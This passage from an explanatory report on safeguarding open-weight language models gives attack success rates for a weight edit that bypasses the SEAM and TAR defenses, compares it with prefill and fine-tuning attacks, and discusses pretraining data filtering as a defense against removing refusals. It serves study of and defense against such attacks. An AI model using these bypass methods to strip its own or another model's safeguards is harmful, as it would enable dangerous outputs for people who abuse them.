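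| Benchmark | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against this attack. TAR gave more, though the paper reports its HarmBench result as 33% in one place and 77% in another, apparently for the same test. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 96 variants of the edit succeeded, which raises the rates. A short prefill was a much weaker attack, adding at most nine percentage points on these 8-billion-parameter models. When Kuo and colleagues included the removal of refusal directions in the safety training, success rates fell by 10% to 20%.

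TAR and SEAM were built to withstand harmful fine-tuning, but a different kind of change bypassed them. Even a flat curve for harmful fine-tuning would have overstated how safe these models were against someone with access to the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep the model from using it. *Deep Ignorance*, the 2025 paper mentioned in section 7, instead tested removing the material before pretraining, using 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training defenses withstand, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

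Ten fine-tuning examples can be enough to undo refusals because the model can already produce the answers. If the subject was filtered out of its training data, an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes far more text and training. The model's ability to give harmful answers should then grow only as it learns the subject, rather than as quickly as refusals can be removed.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone placed in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also requires a developer to decide before pretraining what to leave out, and it suits only harms that depend on specialized knowledge. A model needs no such knowledge to write a threatening letter or a convincing scam, and no filter could remove that ability without also removing much of ordinary language.
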